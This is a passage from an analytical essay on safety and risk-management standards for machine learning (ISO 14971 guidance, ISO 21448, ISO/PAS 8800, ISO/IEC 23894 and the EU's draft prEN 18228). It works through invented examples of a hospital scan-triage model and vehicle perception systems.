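| Verify the controls | Test the model against its acceptance criteria | The lowest acceptable sensitivity |
| Collect and review information after the sale | Count the misses and notice the rise from 10 to 24 | How often to review, and how many misses trigger action |

A small test set gives only a rough estimate of a model's sensitivity. A manufacturer that tests the model on 20 ill patients and detects 19 of them can report a sensitivity of 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. At 75%, the model would miss 50 patients a year. If the manufacturer detects 190 of 200 ill patients, the interval narrows to about 91% to 98%. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 200 ill patients requires scans from about 10,000 people. The manufacturer could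 collect scans of known cases instead, but these may include too many easy ones.

The overall figure can also hide bias. If all 10 missed patients belong to a group of 40 ill patients under 50, the model's sensitivity in that group is only 75%, although it is 95% overall.

Setting a threshold for drift involves a similar choice. Even with an unchanged sensitivity of 95%, the number of misses varies by chance. Suppose the manufacturer accepts a false alarm in at most 5% of reviews. Treating each ill patient as an independent trial gives these results:

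| Patients since the last review | Ill patients | Misses that trigger action | Chance of a false alarm at 95% sensitivity | Chance of detecting a fall to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 6 | 4% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 10 | 3% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 16 | 4% | 97% |

If the manufacturer reviews the model every three months, it can notice the problem early, but each review has little more than an even chance of detecting it. An annual review will almost certainly detect it, but by then the model will have missed about 14 more patients than it should have. The right interval depends on how much harm a delay does, which varies by illness.

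These calculations also depend on someone finding out which unflagged patients were ill. The radiologist eventually reads every scan, so hospitals could report the misses. But a radiologist who trusts the model may look less carefully at unflagged scans and overlook some of the same patients, and the manufacturer's figures would then make the device look better than it is.

### Measuring the hazards

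NSF mainly criticizes the guidance for naming hazards but rarely explaining how to measure them or what level is acceptable. The guidance mentions sample sizes, the reliability of labels and thresholds for detecting drift, but doesn't develop any of them. A manufacturer could follow it and still have no method for producing the figures above. NSF adds that a risk management file can cite the guidance at every clause and still not withstand serious scrutiny.

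Defenders can reply that ISO 14971 has never set numerical limits for any technology. The manufacturer of an infusion pump also has to decide how often the pump may deliver a wrong dose. Limits for a whole sector would make little sense, because a sensitivity acceptable for reordering a queue could be disastrous for a device that decides which patients to send home. NSF itself says the level of detail is arguably appropriate for this type of document.

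I think the reply works against a demand for limits but not against a demand for methods.

ISO could have shown how to calculate a sample size without specifying what sensitivity a device needs. The methods are ordinary statistics, and an annex explaining them would not have expanded the requirements of ISO 14971. This weakness therefore comes from the committee's choice of what to include, and better guidance could fix it.

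No one would have to follow better guidance, so the binding clauses still matter. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls are effective, and a manufacturer that tested 20 ill patients would have trouble showing that it had done so. An assessor who understands the statistics can reject the evidence under that clause, but one who doesn't may accept the 95% figure, and nothing in the standard's text would make the mistake obvious.

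BSI's 2023 guide acknowledges that manufacturers often identify risks from experience with similar devices, and that they may lack this experience for AI. Even a competent manufacturer is then more likely to miss or underestimate a hazard. The table of examples helps, but no document can list failures that nobody has seen yet.

### The exclusion of generative AI

Generative AI, including large language models, was less common when AAMI's committee wrote its report. Baird called the report "a snapshot in time", and in December 2024 he said people were still debating whether to include generative AI. The 2026 draft and the published version exclude it.

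NSF goes too far in calling the exclusion self-contradictory on the grounds that generative models fit the document's definition of machine learning. A scope can leave out part of what a definition covers. NSF's more practical objection is that the boundary is unclear. A manufacturer might build a classifier on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks), clean up images with a generative network, or restrict a language model to a fixed set of answers. In each case, the manufacturer has to decide whether the guidance applies and justify the decision in its risk management file.

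The scan model shows why the type of model is an awkward boundary. If the manufacturer replaced it with a language model that could answer only "urgent" or "not urgent", all the calculations about missed patients would still apply. A device that writes a free-text report on each scan is much harder to assess, because it could omit an illness, invent one or describe a real one misleadingly, and no single sensitivity figure covers all of these errors. According to NSF, the guidance assumes that models have a limited range of outputs, definable right answers and testable criteria. A boundary based on outputs would match those assumptions better.

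The exclusion applies only to the guidance, so ISO 14971 still covers devices that use a language model. Their manufacturers have the same duties as other manufacturers but less guidance on how to meet them.

### What regulators add

Regulators, or bodies they authorise, examine the evidence for most risky devices before a manufacturer can put them on the market, so declaring that it has followed ISO 14971 is not enough. They have also developed their own expectations for machine learning.

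In the United States, the most important addition is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve in 2022. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device. In a change control plan, the manufacturer describes certain changes in advance, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission.

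For the scan model, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the retrained model finds at least 380 of 400 ill patients in a fresh test set. These numbers are invented too, but ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to set numbers of this kind. The manufacturer submits them in the plan to an outside reviewer, who can object that the test set is too small or lacks younger patients. However, manufacturers do not have to submit a plan, and a plan covers only changes they expect to make. A plan alone does not ensure that anyone notices an unexpected fall in sensitivity.

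The FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain also jointly published principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum later issued an international version, which ISO's 2026 draft refers to. The principles call for representative patients, independent training and test data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring of models in use. They overlap heavily with the ISO guidance and also set no numerical limits, so they can't fill the gap that NSF describes.

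According to the Johner Institute's *regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning*, no harmonised standard under the EU's medical device regulations deals specifically with machine learning. Manufacturers that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The EU's AI Act adds separate obligations, and the first harmonised standard under that law covers quality management.

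Guidance alone therefore depends partly on regulators, mainly because they can ask for numbers that the standard does not specify. This has always been true of conventional devices, whose manufacturers also choose their own criteria under ISO 14971. Machine learning increases the dependence because manufacturers and assessors have less experience judging which numbers are reasonable. Without a competent outside reviewer, the manufacturer with 20 test patients might never have to justify testing so few. The ISO guidance came out only in June 2026, so it is too early to tell from recalls of AI devices whether it has helped.

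Unlike the sectors that use IEC 61508, the medical sector separates risk management, covered by ISO 14971, from software development and maintenance, covered by IEC 62304. This made it easier for the ISO committee to leave the risk management process unchanged, but guidance on ISO 14971 cannot close any gaps in how IEC 62304 covers trained models.

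## Road vehicles: why ISO 26262 gained two companion documents

Unlike ISO 14971, ISO 26262 does not cover products that harm people while working as designed. Its users assume the intended function is safe and look for faults that would make the car depart from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that doesn't slow down for potholes. This counts as a malfunction, which developers have to analyse, only if the description of the self-driving function includes slowing down for bad roads.

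ISO's subcommittee for vehicle electronics has filled this gap with two companion documents to ISO 26262. ISO 21448, an International Standard since 2022, covers functions that are inadequate even when they work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800, a Publicly Available Specification from December 2024, covers AI in vehicles.

### Harm with nothing broken

ISO (2022) defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These may be in the specification, which might leave out an uncommon road sign, or in the system's performance, such as a camera that cannot see far enough. An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only when a specific condition of the scene, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The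 insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. No part has failed, and another car of the same model could make the same mistake in the same place.

People can make the outcome worse without causing the error. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a motorway assistant does not make it steer wrongly, but cannot correct it when it does. If the car also has a driver-monitoring camera that fails to detect the closed eyes, harm requires two insufficiencies and two triggering conditions to coincide.

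ISO concedes that one could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. Werling and colleagues think the separation causes problems, because developers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and responsibilities can be left out of both. They add that outside the car industry, an inadequate sensor counts as a functional safety problem.

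The boundary is partly historical. ISO 21448 is not intended for established systems with trusted methods, such as airbags. Yet Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of an airbag that opened, as specified, when the car hit a pothole, and that airbag had the kind of insufficiency ISO 21448 addresses.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely, as Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain. For the emergency brake, invented examples might be:

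| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A car ahead slows on a dry road, and the brake responds correctly | Engineers know that a sign just beyond a bend can cause false braking |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested a car towing a boat, but the brake would respond correctly | Nobody has tested a lorry with a life-size picture of a road on its back, and the brake would ignore it |

The aim is to shrink both unsafe areas. Developers look for triggering conditions through analysis, simulation and long test drives, which moves scenarios from unknown to known. They then improve the function, restrict its use or have it hand control back to the driver, and test the known scenarios again. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a traffic jam system does not operate in rain or at construction sites. Such a restriction can make a scenario safe without improving perception.

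Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, so developers have to estimate the risk that remains. They use traffic statistics to set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. Then they choose a validation target that would show they have met the criterion, such as an endurance run without dangerous behaviour.

ISO 21448 explicitly covers insufficiencies in AI algorithms, but its advice on machine learning is in an informative annex. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the title of the relevant part, Annex D.2, as "Implications for Machine Learning". The 2019 predecessor (ISO, 2019) covered the subject in about two pages headed "Implications for off-line training", meaning training during development, not in the car on the road.

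### What SOTIF left open

SOTIF defines the intended function and its hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, though developers do trace a hazard down to the sensor or algorithm behind it. For example, if the emergency brake misreads signs in low sun, developers following SOTIF would find the condition, judge the risk, change something and test again. But SOTIF has no development requirements for the learned component itself, such as how many low-sun images the training data need or who checks the labels.

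*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), published a month before ISO/PAS 8800, found that car standards lagged behind general AI standards on this point. The car standards covered data implicitly, through test scenarios, but did not generally account for it in safety assurance. Ullrich and colleagues also agreed with an earlier publication that neither functional safety nor SOTIF deals sufficiently with AI. Their survey is a review of documents, so it is better evidence that requirements were missing than of how many accidents the omission would cause.

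The committee had reached a similar view when it proposed the new document. According to BSI's *ISO/NP PAS 8800 Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the purpose was to address gaps in ISO 26262 and extend the annexes of ISO 21448. The car industry had therefore tried guidance on machine learning in 2019 and 2022 before deciding that it needed more.

### A stop sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

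ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced vehicles and focuses on machine learning. It includes some AI that SOTIF leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through much of it for a detector of traffic signs. Hawkins teaches at the University of York and belongs to the British committee that mirrors ISO's subcommittee, so his account is well informed but not independent. The main stages look like this:

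| Stage | What developers must do | In the stop sign example | Work products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Trace each requirement to a vehicle-level requirement or to a possible cause of error, and justify the set | Detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres | Definition of the inputs, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies |
| Design | Justify the type of AI, and argue that the chosen measures are effective | Reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the model | Architecture, development process, finished component |
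| Data | Define a lifecycle for the datasets, analyse their gaps and specify countermeasures | Collect images for every viable combination of weather, light and damage to the sign | Dataset requirements, safety analyses, evidence from each step |
| Verification and validation | Give every test a pass-or-fail criterion, and test the component alone and in the full system | Reach a score of at least 0.90 on a combined measure of detection and position | Verification report, integrated system |

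These stages are iterative. If a test shows that the detector fails in fog, developers may collect more foggy images, change the model or revise the requirement. If the AI system does not fully meet a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs, they must also tell the vehicle's developers, who can then add radar or switch the function off in fog. This suits learned components better than ISO 26262's premise, criticised by Werling and colleagues, that developers resolve every error they find. Other clauses cover safety analysis, monitoring and retraining after release, and confidence in the software tools used for training.

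The data stage adds the most to the older standards. Hawkins lists six conditions that could affect the detector: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. He gives each three or four values, which makes 1,728 combinations. His images, taken on German roads, show 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in each combination would take 74,304 images, and he has about 52,000. Some combinations are not viable, but he still has to fill gaps with synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare. People check random samples of the synthetic images for relevance and accuracy.

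Developers can also meet a data requirement without achieving its purpose. Hawkins requires the images to show only signs found on British roads, and the developers in his example satisfy this by removing German signs that Britain does not use. The remaining images may still lack signs that only Britain uses. Hawkins also requires equal numbers of images of each British sign, which should reveal any missing signs, but only if an assessor applies the requirement literally.

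The detector starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, which reduces the training needed. Ullrich and colleagues warn that adapting a model this way changes its parameters and makes earlier safety evidence obsolete. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to verify the component they put in the car, so they cannot rely on the earlier evidence alone.

The document mostly gives examples of architectural measures rather than rules for them. The image filter in Hawkins's example can trigger a safe state when it rejects a picture. ISO's draft of August 2024 lists many other measures in an informative annex, including redundant channels, detection of unfamiliar inputs and calibration of the model's confidence. Developers choose among these measures and must argue that the combination works.

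All this evidence goes into an assurance argument specific to the project. In Hawkins's example, the argument links the vehicle's requirements to the detector's requirements, then to data that represent the intended roads, and then to the choice and testing of the model. ISO relies on such arguments because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptable level of risk.

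### A new process inside the old one

ISO calls the document "industry-specific guidance", as BSI's proposal did, but it is more than guidance because its clauses contain dozens of "shall" requirements. A developer who never analysed the training data for gaps, for example, could not honestly claim compliance. Hodge and colleagues describe the document as normative but "strictly non-prescriptive" about how developers meet its objectives, which fits the clauses that Hawkins lists.

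It does not replace ISO 26262 either. Developers must still meet that standard's requirements for random hardware faults and ordinary systematic faults, and they carry out the hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They derive test cases for the learned component from an appropriate combination of methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, such as checking values at the boundaries of a range. The August draft lists the parts of ISO 26262 that it tailors or extends: Part 4 on systems, Part 6 on software and Part 8 on supporting processes. An informative annex, which sets no requirements, reviews Parts 4 and 6 for gaps, much as the Waterloo researchers did with Part 6.

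ISO/PAS 8800 adds supplementary requirements for the vehicle as a whole, but for the learned component it comes close to a new process inside the existing one, with its own lifecycle and kinds of evidence. The Waterloo audits pointed towards additions that fit the existing phases. ISO's committee went further by giving datasets their own lifecycle, but kept the overall V-model.

The requirements cover what developers must consider thoroughly, but give little guidance on how much is enough. Developers must define and justify "sufficient measures", but the clauses set no error rates. Werling and colleagues also note that ISO/PAS 8800, unlike Part 6 of ISO 26262, does not vary its methods by integrity level. Without evidence linking training methods to integrity levels, a list of methods graded by level might have given developers false confidence. But without such a list, two assessors can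 reasonably demand very different amounts of evidence for the same detector.

### A risk limit that nobody has divided

Werling and colleagues' main objection is that, for conditional automation (level 3), ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't provide a way to divide the limit on risk for the whole car into measurable targets for the AI component, such as an error rate. ISO/PAS 8800 covers what developers should do once they have such targets, and it relies on the other two standards for deriving them.

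The problem hardly arises at level 2, where the car steers and brakes but the driver has to watch the road. With a lane-keeping assistant, for example, the driver could not control a violent turn of the wheel, so engineers limit the steering force with a simple mechanism that needs no complex perception and that they can develop under ISO 26262. The car may still drift gently, but an attentive driver can correct that. One lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours may therefore be acceptable, and 3,000 hours of test driving without a failure would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is no higher.

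At level 3, the driver may look away and has to take over only when alerted. Nobody corrects a missed obstacle in time, so the perception system has to be far more reliable than tests of the whole car can show. ISO 26262 has no method for dealing with perception that is occasionally wrong. ISO 21448 suggests dividing the vehicle's limit into targets for components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do so because it only mentions the statistical methods they consider essential.

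### Working down from injuries

Under their alternative, the automated car should cause fewer injuries than human drivers do in the same conditions, with a safety margin. In their example, human drivers cause 10 deaths and 140 severe injuries in a billion hours. The developers then divide the permitted risk among the dangerous scenarios.

One such scenario is a stopped vehicle that sticks out into the car's lane. The car meets one every 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour. If it doesn't react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. With a budget for this scenario of one death in a billion hours, the highest permissible probability of failing to react is

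*p* = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in two million encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate that demonstrating this directly would take about two million successful encounters, and the 95% rule used earlier would require six million. At one encounter every 50 hours, even two million would take 100 million hours of driving.

The design therefore uses the two-out-of-three vote between camera, radar and lidar described earlier. If the sensors are equally good and fail independently, the system fails with a probability of about 3*s*², where *s* is the probability that one sensor misses. Setting this equal to *p* gives *s* = 0.0004, or about one miss in 2,450 encounters. Developers need this kind of target before they can use ISO/PAS 8800, and tests can come much closer to supporting it than to supporting *p*.

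It is doubtful, however, that radar and lidar fail independently in this scenario. The obstacle is stationary, and Werling and colleagues warn that both sensors can have trouble telling a stationary object from its background. If both fail in one encounter in 100,000, the system fails at least 20 times as often as allowed, no matter how rarely each sensor fails in other encounters.

The framework therefore includes experiments to find conditions that affect the sensors. A team can easily miss one if the experiment is poorly designed, as a simulated example shows. The team measures how far away a sensor detects the stopped vehicle, and varies that vehicle's sideways position and angle, the car's own speed and the rain. When the team changes one condition at a time and keeps the others at their low values, it finds no clear effect of the angle in 100 runs, but it finds a strong effect in 96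 runs that cover all combinations. The team misses the effect in the first experiment because it varies the angle only at low speed, and in the formula behind the simulated data the angle has a large effect at high speed but none at low speed.

The developers then put the measured errors, traffic data and injury risks into a statistical model and simulate the scenario many times. The first result in the example is about one severe or fatal injury per 900,000 hours, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. In the simulations, the car's speed contributes most of the risk. Shortening the sensors' filtering delay would cause more false braking, and a lower top speed would make the system much less useful. Vehicles usually stick out when the next lane is congested, so the developers instead limit how much faster the car may go than traffic in that lane, which doesn't require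 retraining any of the neural networks.

After release, a team watches for unexpected clusters of emergency manoeuvres and can shut the system down on particular stretches of road.

This method is more complete than what the three ISO documents offer, but there is little public evidence for it. Werling and colleagues chose the numbers for clarity, not realism. They report that BMW's system is performing within expected norms but do not publish the data. The system operates only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They also concede that no known approach can guarantee a complete list of dangerous scenarios. BMW and exida employ two of the four contributors, who naturally favour a framework they helped to develop.

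The framework also conflicts with ISO 26262 in places. ISO 26262 permits a lower automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) for redundant channels only if each channel meets the safety requirement by itself, which no imperfect sensor does. It also derives the ASIL from tables rather than from a calculated failure probability. Werling and colleagues suggest changing both rules in a revised or new standard, so guidance alone would not resolve the conflict.

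### Taking targets from above

A component standard has to take its targets from the vehicle level, because the same detector can be safe in one car and dangerous in another. In the stopped-vehicle example, a late detection does less harm once the developers limit the car's speed, so the same sensors no longer need to be as reliable. No fixed error rate in ISO/PAS 8800 could have been right both before and after that change. ISO therefore leaves hazard and risk analysis out of the document's scope and makes it part of the work on the whole vehicle. Werling and colleagues follow ISO/PAS 8800 when they develop learned components.

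This is a good reason not to put numerical targets in ISO/PAS 8800, but the method is still missing. Hawkins's example shows why the method matters. He starts with an unspecified permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and arrives at a requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames, without showing the calculation. Suppose each sign appears in ten frames. If the detector's errors are independent, it misses a sign in all ten frames about once in ten trillion signs. If it fails on certain muddy signs in every frame and makes no other errors, it can meet the same requirement while completely missing one stop sign in 20.

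ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify their choice of requirements, so a capable assessor should ask which of these detectors they have. Hawkins also requires good performance across different levels of damage and obstruction, which would reveal some groups of missed signs. But neither clause gives an honest developer a method for converting deaths per hour into errors per frame. The criticism therefore applies to the three documents together more than to ISO/PAS 8800 alone. A binding method would fit most naturally in ISO 21448 or in ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems with an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

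The committees will have an opportunity to add one. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. The revision may not produce a full International Standard, but a Publicly Available Specification can last six years at most, so ISO must convert or withdraw the document by the end of 2030. ISO 21448 began as a Publicly Available Specification in 2019 and became an International Standard in 2022, and ISO is now reviewing it as well.

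## ISO/IEC 23894 and the two meanings of risk

ISO 14971, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are for people who build particular products, whereas ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is for any organisation that develops, produces, deploys or uses AI, from a robot manufacturer to a bank. It explains how to apply ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. Like the medical guidance, it relies on guidance alone, but it defines risk differently from the safety standards, and this difference can determine which errors a manufacturer fixes.

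### Guidance on a guideline

*Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022) describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance only, with no requirements and no basis for certification. Deussen edited the standard and works on standards for Microsoft. ISO 31000 has no requirements either, as its subtitle, "Guidelines", suggests. So although ISO/IEC 23894 is a full International Standard, a developer cannot fail an audit against it. It is fairer to judge the standard by whether an honest developer who followed all of its advice would have adequate grounds for calling a product safe.

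ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) follows ISO 31000 clause by clause. It starts with principles, such as involving the people a decision affects. It then covers the framework, which is how leaders assign responsibility for risk and make managing it part of the organisation's work. The last part is the process of setting criteria, identifying and analysing risks, comparing them with the criteria, deciding what to do about them, and monitoring the results.

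Much of ISO/IEC 23894 only refers readers back to ISO 31000. It adds nothing specific to AI for three of the eight principles, or for eight of the twelve subclauses on the framework. The advice it does add is sensible but general. It includes keeping a documented inventory of where an organisation develops or uses AI, comparing a new AI system with the one it replaces, and remembering that ready-made tools let people build AI systems without fully understanding them.

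One annex lists objectives that AI can affect. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, gives 11 of them: accountability, AI expertise, the availability and quality of data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability. Another annex lists seven sources of risk. For the model that sorts hospital scans, they might look like this:

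| Risk source | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the environment | Hospitals use different scanners and treat different patients |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | A radiologist can't see why the model left a scan in the ordinary queue |
| Level of automation | Staff stop checking the order of the queue |
| Machine learning | The training images include too few patients under 50 |
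| System hardware | A processor fails, and scans arrive unsorted |
| System life cycle | Nobody retests the model after a hospital replaces its scanner |
| Technology readiness | The manufacturer uses a new type of model that few hospitals have tried |

Safety engineers would find little to object to in ISO/IEC 23894's seven risk sources, since five have close counterparts among the risk factors in TR 5469, which the same ISO/IEC committee prepared for functional safety. An organisation can therefore use the list to look for problems under either definition of risk, but the definitions matter when it scores them.

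### Whose loss counts

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad. ISO 14971 and IEC 61508 define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This second definition covers only harm, and it counts an injury regardless of who bears the consequences. Under ISO 31000, an injury counts to the extent that it affects one of the organisation's objectives.

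The committees know that the definitions of risk conflict. ISO/IEC 23894 notes that the different definitions "can often cause confusion". ISO's 2026 draft of the medical guidance calls the ISO 31000 definition useful for organisational or business risk, but uses the one in ISO 14971. TR 5469 includes both, labelled "organizational risk" and "functional safety risk". It accepts both as valid concepts for AI but uses only the safety definition.

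### Scoring one error twice

Suppose ten hospitals each use the scan model on 10,000 patients a year, and all ten replace their scanners. As in the earlier example, the model then misses 24 ill patients a year at each hospital instead of 10. If one missed patient in ten suffers a lasting injury from the delay, lasting injuries across the ten hospitals rise from 10 to 24 a year.

Few of these patients ever learn that software put their scan in the slower queue. Only one injured patient in 50 wins a claim against the manufacturer, at a cost of €100,000. Collecting images from the new scanners and retraining the model would cost €300,000. These figures are invented, and so are the decision rules in the table, because both standards leave such rules to the organisation:

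| | Effect on the manufacturer's objectives (ISO 31000) | Harm to patients (ISO 14971) |
|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer counts | Money it loses through claims | Lasting injuries |
| Extra events | One claim every three and a half years | 14 injuries a year |
| Score | €28,000 a year | 2.4 injuries per 10,000 patients, up from 1 |
| Rule for taking action | Five years of losses exceed the cost of retraining | More than 1.5 injuries per 10,000 patients |
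| Decision | Leave the model alone, because €140,000 is less than €300,000 | Retrain the model |

Both columns use the same facts, and neither contains a mistake. Over five years, the manufacturer saves €160,000 by not retraining the model, and 70 more patients suffer lasting injuries. If retraining restored the old sensitivity, preventing each injury would cost about €4,300.

The ways of dealing with a risk also differ. Deussen's list of options under ISO 31000 includes retaining a risk by informed decision, sharing it through insurance, and even increasing it to pursue an opportunity. If an insurer pays all but €10,000 of each claim, the manufacturer's expected loss from claims falls from €28,000 to €2,800 a year, though it must also pay the premium. The same number of patients are injured, so the insurance does not reduce the risk under ISO 14971.

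Under ISO 31000, extra sales to hospitals with the new scanners could also offset the claims. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers weigh the overall remaining risk against the benefits of using the device, but not against their own revenue.

In many cases the two definitions lead to the same decision. An infusion pump that visibly overdoses patients brings lawsuits, recalls and lost customers, so its manufacturer has a business reason to fix it. The definitions lead to different decisions when nobody can trace an injury to its cause. This is a common problem with learned components, because a single missed illness can look like bad luck, and only statistics from many patients show that the model has become worse.

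ISO/IEC 23894 also does not advise the manufacturer to leave the model alone. Safety is one of its 11 objectives, and Deussen's outline of the process has organisations identify what matters to individuals and society as well as to themselves. A manufacturer that made patient safety an objective could decide to retrain the model. But organisations choose their own objectives and criteria, so a manufacturer that gives safety little weight can follow the same steps and do nothing. In that case, following the guidance does not give it adequate grounds for calling the product safe.

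### A layer above product safety

Defenders of ISO/IEC 23894 can reply that it is not a product safety standard. Deussen explained in 2022 that it concerns risks to the organisation and treats effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of managing those risks. He also conjectured that risk management processes are comparable even where their scope differs, citing ISO 14971 as one example. On this view, a company can use ISO/IEC 23894 for its overall decisions and a safety standard for each product.

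This arrangement makes sense because some decisions that affect safety concern more than one product. Top management, for instance, decides whether to start a project and how many specialists to hire. In addition, ISO 14971 places its duties on manufacturers, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 is for users as well. In the example, the hospitals caused the drift by replacing their scanners, and the manufacturer may not have known. A hospital with an inventory of its AI systems could have checked which ones relied on the old scanner.

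The two layers work only if the limit for the product takes priority. If the device causes 2.4 injuries per 10,000 patients and the limit is 1.5, management should not be able to retain that risk because the claims would cost little. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends passing lessons and problems from individual AI projects up to higher levels of the organisation, but it has no requirements, so it can't oblige management to act on them. For a medical device, ISO 14971 and the regulator impose that obligation. A company that sells software for sorting job applications had no comparable risk management standard for its product.

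### The European Union's answer

The EU needed such a standard for its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some in recruitment and medical devices. As under the medical device rules, a system that met a harmonised standard would be legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission therefore had to find out whether the international standards were suitable for this purpose.

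Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), working with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, gave an early and fairly favourable assessment in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*. They found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of the Act's requirements, and they expected dedicated European standards to fill many of the gaps.

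On risk management, the gap turned out to be large. The slides of the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) point out that the Act defines risk as product safety standards do, not as the effect of uncertainty. The JRC's part of the presentation identifies four problems with ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on AI management systems:

- their objectives and terms differ from the Act's, including the definition of risk
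- they focus on organisations more than on products
- they offer mostly guidance and few requirements
- they leave gaps in the technical subjects that the Act covers.

The lack of requirements would have been enough to rule out ISO/IEC 23894. According to the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. The JRC recommended using existing product safety standards as a reference, with additions for software and fundamental rights. It also warned that too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they were abstract or open.

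The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had already approved ISO/IEC 23894 without changes in February 2024, as their *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) records, but adoption did not turn its advice into requirements. Later that year, their joint AI committee declined to develop the risk management standard with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

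The committee wrote its own standard instead, prEN 18228. The May 2026 draft, part of which appears in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, has much more in common with ISO 14971 than with ISO/IEC 23894:

| | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO 14971 | prEN 18228 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Organisations that make or use AI | Medical devices | AI systems in any sector |
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Probability and severity of harm | Probability and severity of harm |
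| What counts as harm | Not part of the definition | Injury, and damage to property or the environment | Injury, and interference with fundamental rights |
| Binding requirements | None | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed limits on risk | None | None | None |

The draft's scope excludes risks to organisations themselves. Its main clauses run from a risk management plan and file to the evaluation of the overall remaining risk, much as in ISO 14971. It adds a clause on testing, which reflects a requirement of the Act. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. The provider of the scan model would have to set a minimum sensitivity before testing, a step that the medical guidance only advises.

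A recruitment software company that followed the draft could not dismiss unfair rejections on the grounds that applicants rarely sue. It could still set a lenient limit, because the draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels.

Including fundamental rights also makes the safety definition harder to apply. Under the draft, someone who looks at a person's data without consent interferes with that person's privacy even if no loss follows. Injury statistics can't show how severe this is compared with a broken arm. The draft also recognises absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, so it is hard to see what an acceptable probability of infringing one would be. An informative annex discusses how to set criteria for rights.

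The European decision is evidence against relying on guidance alone, but partly for a legal reason, since no guidance document, however good, could have created the presumption. The decision provides little support for an entirely new process, because the committee kept the sequence familiar from ISO 14971 and added binding text on testing and rights. The Act also lets providers that already have a risk management process under other EU laws combine it with the one the Act requires, so a medical device manufacturer can extend its existing procedures.

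prEN 18228 is running late. The Act's original timetable set August 2026 as the start of the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and August 2027 for AI in products that already need third-party assessment. The JRC considered it crucial to publish the standards well before the first of these dates. In late 2025, the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

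CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft to their members for comment on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the due date in the iTeh Standards catalogue. The catalogue lists publication for 30 March 2027. The EU must then assess the standard and cite it in its Official Journal before compliance creates any legal presumption.

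## Processes written for learned systems: AMLAS, UL 4600 and aviation

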